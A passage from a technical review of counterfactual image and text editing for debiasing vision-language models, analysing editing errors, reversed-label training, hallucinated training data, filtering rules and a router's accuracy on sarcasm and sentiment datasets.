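Suppose researchers want to debias a model that uses glasses as a sign of age. If their generator adds glasses whenever it makes someone older, the edited pictures will contain the spurious correlation they should help to remove.

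These examples are few and the method is old, but newer editors also have trouble with faces. *Causal-Adapter* compares three of them with its own method, which adds a small trained network to a generator to set attributes such as age directly instead of through words. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier detected the requested change.

| Editor | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
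| Qwen-Image-Edit | 62 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | 34 | 46 | 88 | 76 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 44 | 68 | 86 | 94 |
| Causal-Adapter | 72 | 100 | 80 | 40 |

Every accuracy figure in this comparison is an even number, which suggests that the test used only about 50 faces, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the three general editors did much better on beards, a single visible feature, than on age, which involves many small changes.

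The beard edits also seem to have changed people's gender. The classifier got the gender right in only 36% to 50% of the pictures after beard edits, compared with 84% to 100% after age edits. An early version of the Causal-Adapter method gave women male facial features along with a beard, so some of the apparent gender changes are probably real.

Some of these apparent failures may be classifier errors, though. The classifier was trained on photos of celebrities, which presumably include almost no bearded women, so it may classify anyone with a beard as a man and count even a perfect edit as a failure. The same spurious correlation can affect both the generator and the model used to check its output, and these figures can't distinguish one model's errors from the other's.

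It isn't always clear what an edit should leave unchanged. If an edit moves a lamp, the shadows should move too, and making a man older might reasonably thin his hair. The Causal-Adapter method handles this with a graph, usually supplied by a person, of which attributes affect which others. For debiasing, the right choice depends on what researchers are testing. To find out whether a model uses hair to estimate age, they need to change only the hair, even if the result looks a little odd.

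### Editing an image that is already edited

Errors can also build up when a pipeline edits the same picture more than once. *UmniBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests eight models that can both draw and read images. Each model draws a scene, edits it so that the objects interact and one detail changes, and then replaces one of the objects. For example, a lion hunting a zebra might become an elephant standing peacefully beside a zebra. After each step, the model answers three questions about its own picture.

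GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.3% after the first picture to 80.6% after the first edit and 65.8% after the second. Bagel-Think's fell from 87.4% to 80.0% and then 66.6%, and the other six models also got worse at each step. In one example, OmniGen2 returned nearly the same picture three times, and the last one had a large dark patch.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the low final scores. First, if the initial edit fails, the second starts from a wrong picture, and any noise in a generated picture grows when the model edits it again. Second, the last step requires more reasoning, because the model has to predict how the new pair of objects would behave.

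The benchmark can't show how much each reason contributes, because no model starts the last step from an error-free picture. The scores also mix drawing errors with reading errors, since each model answers questions about its own pictures. A separate test of image editors reduces this mixing by using other models to draw the first picture and answer the questions. Nano Banana's score still fell from 77.0% after the first edit to 70.2% after the second, and Qwen-Image-Edit's fell from 80.8% to 64.1%.

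Most counterfactuals need only one edit, but a pipeline can easily add extra passes by accident. If an edit fails, the retry should start from the original photo, not the failed picture. Wang and colleagues added a pass on purpose by having Gemini redraw existing photos before it edited them. They also used redrawn pictures as their ordinary images, so that a model couldn't tell ordinary from altered images by Gemini's style. The extra pass seems worthwhile when people check every result, as they did here.

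### Reading the edited images correctly

A good edit is useful only if models can interpret it correctly. Wang and colleagues tested models on the 510 accepted images and on 650 ordinary ones. Two people had read each accepted image as intended, so bad editing can't explain most of the models' mistakes on those images. The test therefore separates model errors from editing errors better than one using images that people had only screened for quality.

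Qwen3-VL 32B correctly named the direction an object was facing in 93.3% of the ordinary images and 45.9% of the altered ones. Its accuracy on spatial relations fell from 83.2% to 41.2%. It did worst at counting the legs of altered animals, with 4.2% correct, compared with 21.3% for Gemma-4 31B.

The result for direction should be read with care, because the ordinary objects always faced front, back, left or right, while the altered ones always faced up or down. The model may simply be worse at recognising "up" and "down", whatever the object. It had the vocabulary, since it got 78.2% right on simple drawings that used all six directions. It also seems to favour the common directions. When the researchers replaced the image with a short text such as "A girl carrying an umbrella", it still guessed 42.1% of the ordinary directions correctly, but only 2.7% of the altered ones.

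The models were much more accurate when the prompt included 16 other images as worked examples, each with the question and the correct answer. The examples were balanced so that no answer was much more common than the others. On altered leg counts, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose from 4.2% to 35.8%, and Gemma-4 31B's from 21.3% to 70.1%. The study's totals imply a larger rise for Qwen3-VL, to nearly 50%. On altered colours, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7%.

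Across all five tasks, the examples raised this model's accuracy by 15.1 points on altered images and lowered it by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. The 235-billion-parameter version gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Smaller models gained less. Vo and colleagues had earlier found that examples helped little with altered images. Wang and colleagues attributed this to using too few examples, with too little variety in their answers.

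A longer prompt doesn't explain the gains. With randomness removed from its answers, Qwen3-VL 32B got 32.1% of all leg counts right without examples and 54.4% with them. When the images in the examples were blank, it got 28.4%. Examples of counting simple shapes raised its score to 43.5%, so some of the benefit comes from seeing that the task is to count.

Another experiment suggests that recognising the animal makes the model worse at counting its legs. The researchers identified the image tokens that the model used mainly to recognise the animal, for example as a peacock, and blocked them while the model answered. Accuracy on leg counting rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%.

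Examples can't supply an ability that the model lacks. They helped less with counting four or five legs than with counting fewer, so a five-legged dog is still a hard case even with good examples. They didn't reliably help with counting between 8 and 16 plain shapes, and they made Qwen3-VL 32B about seven points worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals.

The examples also need correct labels. When the researchers shuffled the answers in 32 examples of simple tasks, Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model barely changed. Shuffling every answer is much worse than mislabelling a few, but the result shows that larger models use the labels. If a pipeline takes its examples from unchecked edits, mislabelled ones, such as a four-legged dog labelled "five", could make its checker worse.

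A checker can reject good pictures because of its priors, but it may also accept a picture that lacks the intended change if someone tells it what the picture should show. Lei and colleagues found in early tests that Qwen3-VL sometimes gave high scores to pictures that had kept their ordinary appearance. After they rewrote its instructions to make it look for flaws, its scores for counterfactual pictures agreed fairly well with people's, though not as well as its scores for ordinary pictures did.

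## What faulty counterfactuals do to the debiased model

The harm from a faulty counterfactual depends on how a method uses it. A faulty counterfactual used at prediction time can spoil only the answer to one input, but one used in training changes the model and can affect every later answer.

### Subtracting a faulty prediction

To correct a prediction, Wu and colleagues compute

corrected scores = p0 − α × pi − β × pt

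Here α and β set how much of the image-context and text-context predictions to subtract. The researchers search between 0 and 1 for the values that give the highest F1 score on validation data. The corrected scores no longer add up to 1, and some can be negative, but the model only has to pick the label with the highest score.

Suppose a post is not sarcastic, but the model gives "sarcastic" 0.55 and "not sarcastic" 0.45. The table shows the results of applying only the text correction, with β = 0.4. Each pair lists "sarcastic" first.

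| Context-only text | pt | Corrected scores | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.37 | Corrects the error |
| Faulty | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.15 | Deepens the error |
| Uninformative | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.25 | Leaves the order unchanged |

The mask should hide the core words and leave a misleading one, such as "weather". A faulty mask hides "weather" instead and leaves the words that show the post is sincere, so the method subtracts real evidence. After rescaling, the model's confidence in the wrong label rises from 55% to 75%.

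A mask that hides nothing at all does less harm than this swap. If the copy were identical to the original, pt would equal p0, and the subtraction would shrink both scores by 40% without changing their order. (Wu and colleagues leave out the photo when they run the text copy, so the two predictions would still differ somewhat.)

A small β limits the damage. With two labels, the correction reverses an answer only if β times the lead that the context alone gives that answer is larger than the answer's original lead. At β = 0.4, no text counterfactual, sound or faulty, can overturn an answer that the model gives with more than 70% confidence. At β = 1, this protection almost disappears. A post with scores of 0.90 and 0.10 would change label if its context alone gave 0.95 and 0.05, even though the context and core content agree.

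Wu and colleagues tested different coefficients on models without task training. Qwen2-VL-7B was most accurate with coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.2, and InternVL2.5-4B with one between 0.1 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Values of 1.0 could lower accuracy, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. They label the two coefficients inconsistently, so it isn't clear which one applies to the text.

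### Whether a gain means less bias

Because Wu and colleagues tune the coefficients for F1, the correction can raise F1 without removing any bias. Research on contrastive decoding, a related method meant to reduce hallucinated objects, shows how this can happen. The method runs the model again on a damaged input, such as a photo with added noise, and subtracts the resulting output scores from the original ones.

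Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested it with LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's yes/no questions about objects, half of which have the answer "yes". The model mostly answered "no" to noisy photos, so subtracting those answers made "yes" more likely, almost regardless of the picture. The noise was meant to make the model report objects that weren't there, so that the subtraction would make "yes" less likely.

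On COCO photos, the model had said "yes" only 39.2% of the time, so this shift toward "yes" raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set of GQA photos, the model already said "yes" too often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, paired hallucinated "yes" answers with correct ones and checked whether the subtraction penalizes the hallucinated one more, as a useful method should. With noisy photos, it did so in 52.3% of pairs, which is about chance. Two other ways of damaging the input reached 63.9% and 69.1%.

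Bendre and colleagues call even these effects too weak to be useful, because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the push. That seems too harsh, since hallucinations are probably a small share of all "yes" answers, which keeps the percentage low even for a fairly selective method. Their stronger evidence is that the models' captions scored as well or better when the subtracted quantity was replaced with random noise of similar size.

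Wu and colleagues' counterfactuals keep the context and hide the core content, so they may capture bias better than a noisy photo. A simple control would be to subtract the same average context-only prediction from the model's prediction for every post. If that gave the same gain, the individual counterfactuals would add nothing.

### Training with reversed labels

In training, Wu and colleagues add context-only inputs with the wrong label. For a post that gets both kinds of copy, the loss is

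loss = −log P(y | image, text) − log P(ŷ | image context) − log P(ŷ | text context)

where y is the true label and ŷ the reversed one. The first term rewards the right answer to the full post, and the other two reward the wrong answer to the context alone. The researchers also considered putting the subtraction itself into the loss, but this needs three runs of the model per training step and can be numerically unstable.

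If the mask misses the core content, the training data contains the same evidence under both labels. Let e be the number of such copies per original post, and let q be the probability that the model gives the true label. If the model can't tell the copies from the originals, it has to use the same q for both, and the loss per original post is

−log q − e × log(1 − q)

The derivative is zero when 1/q = e/(1 − q), so the optimum is q = 1/(1 + e). With e = 0.2, raising the model's confidence in the true label above about 0.83 doesn't help.

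The model still ranks the true label first until e reaches 1, so evenly spread faults reduce its confidence more than its accuracy. By Wu and colleagues' criteria, only around a tenth of posts in MMSD2.0 need debiasing, so q would stay at about 0.9 even if every copy were faulty. But faults probably cluster. If the mask always misses the template in "nothing says equality like discrimination", and every post with that template gets a copy, then e is 1 for those posts and the model learns to ignore a real sign of sarcasm.

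The model can probably tell the copies from normal posts, though, because they contain placeholders or a blurred area, and the text or the photo is missing entirely. It could then learn to flip its answer whenever it sees a mask. This would lower the loss without changing how the model uses "weather" in normal posts, so the copies would have little effect, good or bad, whether or not they were faulty. Masking a few unimportant words in normal posts would show whether the answers flip, but Wu and colleagues report no such test.

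### The wrong label or no label

A reasonable argument for reversing labels is that it can stop a word from predicting the label. In the invented dataset from the first section, 36 of the 50 posts with "weather" were sarcastic. If all 50 get a context-only copy with the label reversed, the copies add 14 sarcastic examples and 36 sincere ones. The word then appears in 50 examples under each label.

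This works only if the copies cover the whole group. If only the 14 sincere posts are copied, with the copies labeled "sarcastic", the share of "weather" examples labeled sarcastic rises from 72% to 78%. Wu and colleagues mostly choose posts whose context makes the true label less likely, and here those would tend to be the 14 sincere ones. Reversed labels could therefore strengthen the link between "weather" and sarcasm that they are supposed to break.

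Another objection is that a correctly generated context-only input has no correct answer, yet the loss is lowest when the model is certain of a wrong one. A neutral target, such as the overall share of each label, would better match the information in the input. With three sentiment labels, the formula also doesn't specify which of the two wrong labels to use.

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, teach a model to answer "Unknown" instead. They use three versions of each image:

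- In the original, the model should give the correct answer.
- With the evidence masked, it should answer "Unknown".
- With irrelevant regions masked, it should still give the correct answer, so that it doesn't learn to answer "Unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

When the evidence is hidden, training penalises any guess, and penalises a correct one more, because the model can't have got the answer from the evidence.

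Qwen2.5-VL lists the things that matter for a question, and a detector finds them in the image. All other candidate regions count as irrelevant. If the detector misses the evidence, this produces two faulty examples. In one, the evidence is still visible but the label is "Unknown", which teaches the model to hold back. In the other, the evidence is gone but the model should still give the answer, which teaches it to guess. Teaching the model to hold back is usually less harmful than teaching it a wrong answer.

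The table shows accuracy, in percent, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after three kinds of training.

| Training | VQAv2 | OKVQA | DocVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 67.0 | 58.9 | 92.0 | 79.1 |
| Original images only | 61.2 | 42.0 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| Original and masked images | 66.5 | 55.7 | 84.3 | 73.0 |
| Full method, with reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 61.7 | 94.0 | 82.9 |

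Training on the original images alone badly damaged the model, and adding the masked images repaired most of the damage. Xu, Jing and colleagues credit the masked images with large gains, such as 32 points on DocVQA, a test about scanned documents, but these gains are measured against the damaged model. The full method improves on the starting model, but it also rewards the model for pointing to the right region, so the masked images may not account for all of the improvement.

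After the full training, the model answered "Unknown" to 64.1% of questions whose evidence the researchers had masked by hand, compared with 46.1% for the better of two rival models. Some of the remaining answers may be legitimate, since a model could answer some of the test questions from general knowledge, without the picture.

Neither study compares "Unknown" with a reversed label on the same data. "Unknown" seems the safer choice, at least when the masks are unreliable.

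### The measured gains, and what they leave open

Wu and colleagues ran each method five times, and the table gives the average and spread in percent. "Correction" means the subtraction at prediction time, and "training" means reversed labels without subtraction. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three sentiment labels.

| Model | MMSD2.0 accuracy | MVSA-Multi accuracy | MVSA-Multi macro-F1 |
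|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | 86.74 ± 0.29 | 69.79 ± 0.44 | 61.15 ± 0.71 |
| with correction | 87.68 ± 0.51 | 71.46 ± 0.87 | 60.68 ± 0.93 |
| with training | 88.13 ± 0.34 | 70.79 ± 0.66 | 60.55 ± 1.40 |
| InternVL2.5, fine-tuned | 85.76 ± 0.57 | 71.02 ± 0.35 | 58.37 ± 1.36 |
| with correction | 86.34 ± 0.59 | 71.52 ± 0.95 | 60.20 ± 1.24 |
| with training | 86.26 ± 0.39 | 71.52 ± 0.75 | 60.08 ± 1.30 |

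The correction's gain for Qwen2-VL on sarcasm is probably real, though it amounts to only about 23 of the 2,409 test posts. InternVL2.5 gained about half a point, which could be chance. An earlier text-only correction had already brought Qwen2-VL to 87.55%, so adding image counterfactuals made almost no difference there.

Part of the correction's gain may come from the kind of shift that Yin and colleagues describe. The fine-tuned Qwen2-VL labelled about 11% more posts as sarcastic than were sarcastic. With the correction, the excess fell to about 8%, precision rose by 2.0 points and recall fell by 0.9 points. Such a shift doesn't explain the results of reversed-label training, which raised both precision and recall.

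The drops in Qwen2-VL's macro-F1 are smaller than the spread, so they may also be due to chance. If the drop with the correction is real, it affects the rarer labels. Accuracy and the F1 average weighted by label frequency both rose, so F1 for "neutral" or "negative" must have fallen. If the other two labels improved equally, F1 for "negative" fell by about four points. But InternVL2.5's macro-F1 rose, so the method doesn't lower macro-F1 in every model.

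These results can't show how much faulty counterfactuals matter, because Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many were faulty or add faults on purpose. They also tested on posts from the same datasets. If "weather" is also linked to sarcasm in the test posts, a model that doesn't rely on the word could lose accuracy, and a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model has stopped relying on it. A test set without that link would be more informative, as would a comparison with randomly placed masks.

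Older work on visual question answering shows why random controls matter. Two methods trained a model to rely on image regions that people had marked as relevant. On VQA-CPv2, a test that penalises guessing the usual answer, one method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 46.7%. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports similar gains with randomly chosen regions, even when the regions changed on every pass through the data.

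That doesn't prove good regions are useless. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that a common way of matching marked regions to objects selected 5.4 objects per question, when only 2.6 were relevant. If half the supposedly good cues are wrong, they may well do no better than random ones.

Imprecise masks can also be good enough for some purposes. *VC-OPD* (2026) trains a small model with counterfactual images that help estimate how much each word of an answer depends on the picture. Blurring, erasing objects and dropping random patches all gave better results than using no counterfactuals. An unrelated picture did much worse. For this method, keeping the right context seems to matter more than removing exactly the right pixels.

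### How many errors training can absorb

In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) work out when edited text helps more than it harms. In their example, the label is about a beer's smell, but reviewers who praise the smell usually praise the taste too. A model has to pick the sentence about smell and reverse it. If it picks the sentence about taste instead, the edited review still contains "This beer smells great" but has a negative label.

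Let a be the share of edits that pick the wrong sentence. If the rewriting step also makes mistakes at rate a, the original and edited reviews together give

P(label | real cue) = (1 − a) × original value + a × 0.5

P(label | spurious cue) = a × original value + (1 − a) × 0.5

The table applies these formulas to a real cue that originally predicts the label 90% of the time and a spurious one that predicts it 85% of the time.

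| Wrong edits | Real cue | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 82% | 57% |
| 40% | 74% | 64% |
| 60% | 66% | 71% |

When more than about 53% of the edits are wrong, the spurious cue becomes the better predictor. Plyler and Chi use a stricter standard, which requires the edits to remove more information from the spurious cue than from the real one. This lowers the break-even point in this example to about 37%. The break-even point would differ for other cues, and these formulas don't cover reversed labels.

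They then train a new selector on the combined data and repeat the process. The errors shrink from round to round if the first selector's error rate is below a threshold, but above it they grow until the selector follows the spurious cue. A model that keeps retraining on its own counterfactuals could therefore become more biased, even if the same method works well when the initial error rate is lower.

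Even edits with correct labels can harm the model. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows mathematically that changing only some of the real evidence can leave a model worse than making no edits at all. For example, exaggerated praise and an eye-roll emoji may both signal sarcasm. If the edits change only the praise, the emoji appears equally often under both labels, so the model learns to ignore it.

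*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes an experiment that varies the noise directly. The researchers trained BERT, a text model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and added noise either to the words people had marked as evidence or to the other words. The table shows accuracy on sentences from the same dataset and from a different one, MNLI.

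| Noise | Evidence, same dataset | Other words, same dataset | Evidence, MNLI | Other words, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 10% | 87.1 | 88.7 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| 50% | 78.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| 100% | 69.7 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 61.9 |

Noise in the evidence did more damage, as expected. But on MNLI, the first 10% of noise lowered scores by about seven points wherever it was, so a model that does only slightly worse on familiar data may do much worse on new data.

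Training on generated data has had mixed results. In *VeriSciQA* (2025), training on unfiltered generated questions about scientific figures lowered average performance by 0.37%, while training on an equally large set of fully checked questions raised it by 2.05%. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) reports that a driving model had a larger error when trained on counterfactual reasoning for every scene than when trained on it for a filtered subset, though some of the extra reasoning may have been unnecessary rather than wrong.

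Le and colleagues, by contrast, found that keeping only the image-text pairs that people had labelled correctly made little difference to how well a model matched new images with captions, and concluded that this filtering wasn't needed. Removing pairs also leaves less data, which may have offset some of the benefit.

### Hallucinations in training data

Hallucinated descriptions can make a model both more useful and less truthful. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied LLaVA-Instruction-158K, a set of 158,000 training examples that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. By automatic estimates, 28.1% of the sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, 36.0% had a wrong relation and 33.7% had a wrong attribute.

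Training MiniGPT-4 on this data more than doubled its score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, from 539 to 1,149, but it also raised the model's average hallucination rate from 9.2% to 21.7%.

To clean the data, Yu and colleagues checked each description against several other models:

1. A parser splits the description into objects, attributes and relations.
2. ChatGPT writes a question about each one, such as what is in the background.
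3. Three multimodal models answer the question from the image.
4. A text model scores how well each answer agrees with the description.
5. If the average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT removes the claim.

This cleaning step relies on models disagreeing when a claim is false. If all three models are prone to add a clock to a kitchen wall, an invented clock can remain in the data. After cleaning, 8.3% of sentences still had invented objects and 20.7% still had wrong relations.

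Yu and colleagues also added counterfactual examples that put an often-hallucinated object into a scene where it is rare but plausible. In most cases, their score for a candidate scene simplifies to

score = m / n

Here n is how often an object in the scene appears with the hallucinated object, and m is how often it appears with the hallucinated object's most common companion. Suppose the hallucinated object is a clock, and clocks appear most often with tables. If cats appear with tables in 60 photos and with clocks in 4, a scene with a cat scores 60/4 = 15. The method then pastes a clock into the scene and adds a sentence that mentions it.

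The table shows how MiniGPT-4 performed after training on each version. The middle columns give the percentage of its sentences with each kind of error.

| Training data | Invented objects | Wrong relations | Wrong attributes | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.3 | 1,149 |
| Cleaned | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 | 1,207 |
| Cleaned, with counterfactuals | 16.6 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 1,276 |

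A second model, mPLUG-Owl, showed the same pattern. When the researchers stopped favouring rare combinations, the models hallucinated more. When they dropped the part of the score that keeps scenes plausible, the added examples became less sensible and performance fell.

Both models are old, and adding counterfactuals also increased the amount of data. Still, cleaning alone nearly halved the rate of invented objects in MiniGPT-4's output, which is good evidence that models learn hallucinations from their training descriptions.

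### Learning from pairs of images

Sun and colleagues, whose editing process the first section described, report that image editing "succeeds" for 4,396 of 5,079 samples, or 86.6%. This probably means that the editor returned an image, because their detailed account gives the figure with the editor's running time and cost, before any check of the content. Elsewhere, however, they describe it as passing validation. A multimodal model then rejected about a third of those images, leaving 2,959 pairs, or 58.3% of the original samples.

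That check was also weaker than described. A pair is supposed to pass only if the correct answer changes, but the printed prompt doesn't include the question or the answers. The model receives both images and the edit instruction, and rates how faithfully the second image follows the instruction. An edit could follow the instruction and still leave two plausible answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,365 of the pairs and kept 594 for testing. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered correctly for both images. In self-distillation, the model learns from a slowly updated copy of itself that also receives a hint about the answer.

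| Training | Pairs correct (%) | Average on seven standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.64 | 77.29 |
| Self-distillation on original images | 60.61 | 79.81 |
| Self-distillation on both images | 59.12 | 79.43 |
| Both images, plus the change between them | 65.82 | 80.97 |

Most of the improvement came without any edited images, and simply adding them didn't help. The extra gain came from teaching the student how the teacher's predictions change between the two images in a pair. The test pairs come from the same process as the training pairs and may share its faults. The 1.16-point gain over plain self-distillation on the standard tests is therefore better evidence than the larger gain on the test pairs.

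A failed edit may do less harm here than in training with fixed labels, because the student learns from the teacher's prediction for each image rather than from the planner's target answer. If the editor leaves a dog unchanged, the teacher's prediction barely changes, and the student correctly learns to keep its own prediction about the same.

Errors in the teacher are a bigger risk. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to its scores. When they added the same strong error for both images, the full method still got 64.0% of pairs right, because an error common to both cancels out in the comparison. Without the comparison, the result fell to 47.0%. With opposite errors for the two images, the full method fell to 55.2%, slightly below the 56.0% without the comparison. (They say that a larger, fixed teacher supplied the scores, but the error-free result matches their self-distilled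 model, so the exact setup is unclear.)

The effect of a training prior depends on how the teacher misreads the edited image. A teacher that answers "four" for both a normal dog and a five-legged one may still assign "five" a slightly higher probability after the edit, and comparing the two outputs passes that increase on to the student. If the teacher doesn't detect the extra leg at all, the student learns that the leg makes no difference.

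## Filtering counterfactuals by the model's own predictions

Wu and colleagues filter counterfactuals using the model's own predictions, which can remove faulty ones before they reach the training data. They compare the true label's probability on the full post (p0) with its probability on the text context alone (pt) and on the image context alone (pi), and use the differences to decide which context-only copies go into training.

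### Five rules and a tolerance

A context counts as harmful if it lowers the probability of the true label by more than a tolerance ε compared with the full post, and as helpful if it raises that probability by more than ε. Wu and colleagues set ε to 0.1. The table gives one invented example for each of their five rules, with p0 = 0.60 throughout.

| pt | pi | Verdict | Copies used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
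| 0.75 | 0.80 | Both contexts help, so no debiasing | None |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | Image context harms, text context helps | Image |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | Text context harms, image context helps | Text |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Both contexts harm | Both |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | Anything else, so exclude | None |

In the last row, the image context is clearly harmful, but the text context is within 0.1 of p0. Wu and colleagues describe the image rule as covering text that helps or is neutral, but their formula requires the text to help by more than 0.1, so it excludes this post.

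The rules work well on the sincere post from the previous section, where the model gave the true label a probability of 0.45. That probability fell to 0.20 with the sound text copy, which therefore counts as harmful, and rose to 0.75 with the faulty one, which counts as helpful. So only the sound copy can enter training.

### A harmless context can count as harmful

The rules do worse when the model is already right. Suppose the model assigns the true label a probability of 0.95 on the full post and 0.50 on each context alone. With two roughly balanced labels, an uninformative context should produce 0.50, so the masks have worked and there is no bias to remove. But because 0.50 is far below 0.95, the rules classify both contexts as harmful, and both copies enter training with the wrong label.

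A context can score below p0 because it pushes the model toward the wrong label or because it lacks the evidence in the full post. If every mask were perfect and every context neutral, the rules would mostly sort posts by whether the model was right. Posts with p0 above 0.6 would get both copies, and posts with p0 below 0.4 would count as needing no debiasing, because the neutral context's score of 0.50 would be an improvement. It would be better to compare each context with the model's prediction when both the core content and the context are masked.

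By this reasoning, "both" should be the largest category for an accurate model with good masks. Yet Wu and colleagues, using InternVL2.5, report that it covers only 2.0% of the training posts in MMSD2.0 and 2.2% in MVSA-Multi. In MMSD2.0, another 4.2% need only image debiasing and 7.0% need only text debiasing.

A post with p0 = 0.95 can't fall under "no debiasing", "image" or "text", because each of these requires a context to score above 1.05. It either counts as "both" or drops out, and it drops out only if at least one context-only copy still gives the true label 0.85 or more. So if the model was confident on most posts and the researchers applied the rules as printed, most posts had a masked copy from which the model could still predict the true label. That would mean either that the masks leave in a lot of core content or that the contexts are very strong shortcuts.

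There are other possible explanations. Wu and colleagues take the probabilities from "the base model" but don't say whether they had already fine-tuned it, and a model without task training would probably be less confident. Their code may also differ from the printed rules. The context-only predictions would help settle this, but they don't report them.

It is also unclear how Wu and colleagues count excluded posts. They later sort all 2,409 test posts into four categories, none of which is for excluded posts, so these probably count as "no debiasing". That category would then include both posts whose contexts clearly help and posts that the rules couldn't classify. The share of posts that need debiasing is uncertain too. Wu and colleagues put it at around 10% for MMSD2.0, but their training percentages add up to 13.2%, and the share in the test results is 23.6%. The training figures are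 for InternVL2.5 and the test results may be for Qwen2-VL, which could explain some of the gap.

### Errors the rules miss

The rules measure a change in confidence, but the mask itself can cause that change. If a model assigns "not sarcastic" a probability of 0.70 for any partly masked post, it assigns the true label 0.30 on both masked copies of a sarcastic post. When that post has p0 = 0.60, the rules count both contexts as harmful.

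The rules can also reject a correct mask. If the model misreads the board of delayed trains, it never uses the evidence there, so masking the board barely changes the prediction and the rules discard the post.

A third error is to miss bias that happens to produce the right answer. If a sarcastic post contains "weather", the model might give the true label 0.60 on the full post, 0.80 on the text context and 0.75 on the image context. Under the rules, the post needs no debiasing, even though the model may be relying heavily on "weather". When such posts are left out, reversed labels can strengthen the word's link to sarcasm.

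All three probabilities come from the biased model, and the rules also depend on the true label. When there are only two possible labels, mislabelling a post changes every "helps" to "harms" and every "harms" to "helps". A post that needs no debiasing then gets both copies, and one that should get an image copy gets a text copy instead.

The fixed tolerance of 0.1 is also a weakness, because the range of probabilities differs between models. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked models whether each object in their own captions was in the image. Rejecting the least certain 35% of objects required a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so they ranked the objects by certainty and rejected a fixed share. Wu and colleagues could set their tolerance in a similar way, separately for each model.

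### The router and the three experts

The rules require the true label, which is unknown at prediction time, so Wu and colleagues train a router to predict the category instead. The router is a classifier built on CLIP, an image-text matching model, and its inputs are the original text and image and their context-only copies. Its training targets are the categories that the rules assigned using the true labels.

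The router decides which of three separately trained models, called experts, contribute to the answer:

- The general expert learns from ordinary posts.
- The image expert also learns from image-context copies with reversed labels, taken from posts where the image context counts as harmful.
- The text expert does the same with text-context copies.

If g, u and v are the predictions of the general, image and text experts, the final scores are

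scores = g + a × u + b × v

The weights a and b are zero for experts that the router leaves out. Otherwise the researchers choose them on validation data, separately for each category. They add the experts' predictions here, whereas their simpler correction subtracts context-only predictions. They don't make clear whether the image and text experts receive the full post or only the context. If the experts receive the full post, some of the gain may come from combining several models, which often helps even without debiasing. Combining three ordinarily trained models would be a useful control.

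Wu and colleagues also describe the router as quality control that discards unreliable or inconsistent counterfactuals. But its training targets don't indicate whether a mask was correct. The router learns to imitate the rules, so it can reproduce their mistakes.

### How often the router finds the posts that need debiasing

The table shows the router's choices for the 2,409 test posts in MMSD2.0. Each row is a category according to the rules, and the last column is the share the router identified correctly.

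| Category by the rules | Router: none | Router: image | Router: text | Router: both | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,734 | 29 | 72 | 5 | 94.2% |
| Image | 140 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6.5% |
| Text | 230 | 3 | 36 | 1 | 13.3% |
| Both | 129 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7.6% |

The router chooses "no debiasing" for 2,233 posts, or 92.7%. Its overall accuracy is (1,734 + 10 + 36 + 11)/2,409, or 74.3%. This is lower than the accuracy of always choosing "no debiasing", which would be right for 1,840 posts, or 76.4%.

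Accuracy isn't the best measure, however, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If the router misses a post that needs debiasing, the post keeps its ordinary prediction, whereas debiasing a post unnecessarily may turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Wu and colleagues chose the router's final version by its F-0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall, so they deliberately accepted many missed cases.

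The router is somewhat better than random selection at finding posts that need debiasing. Of the 176 posts it sends for debiasing, 70 (40%) need some form of it according to the rules, compared with 24% of all posts. It picks the right kind of debiasing for 57 of those 70.

In a second table in the same work, the router for Qwen2-VL identifies 13.5% of the image cases with a precision of 45.5%, but the matrix above implies a precision of 22.2%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The router for InternVL2.5 selects posts for debiasing much more readily. It identifies 42.9% of the text cases but only 77.1% of the posts that need no debiasing.

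### What routing gains

Despite these weak results, routing improves the final answers. The table shows results, in percent, for the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL. "Routed correction" applies the earlier subtraction only where the router selects it, and the full method combines the router with the three experts.

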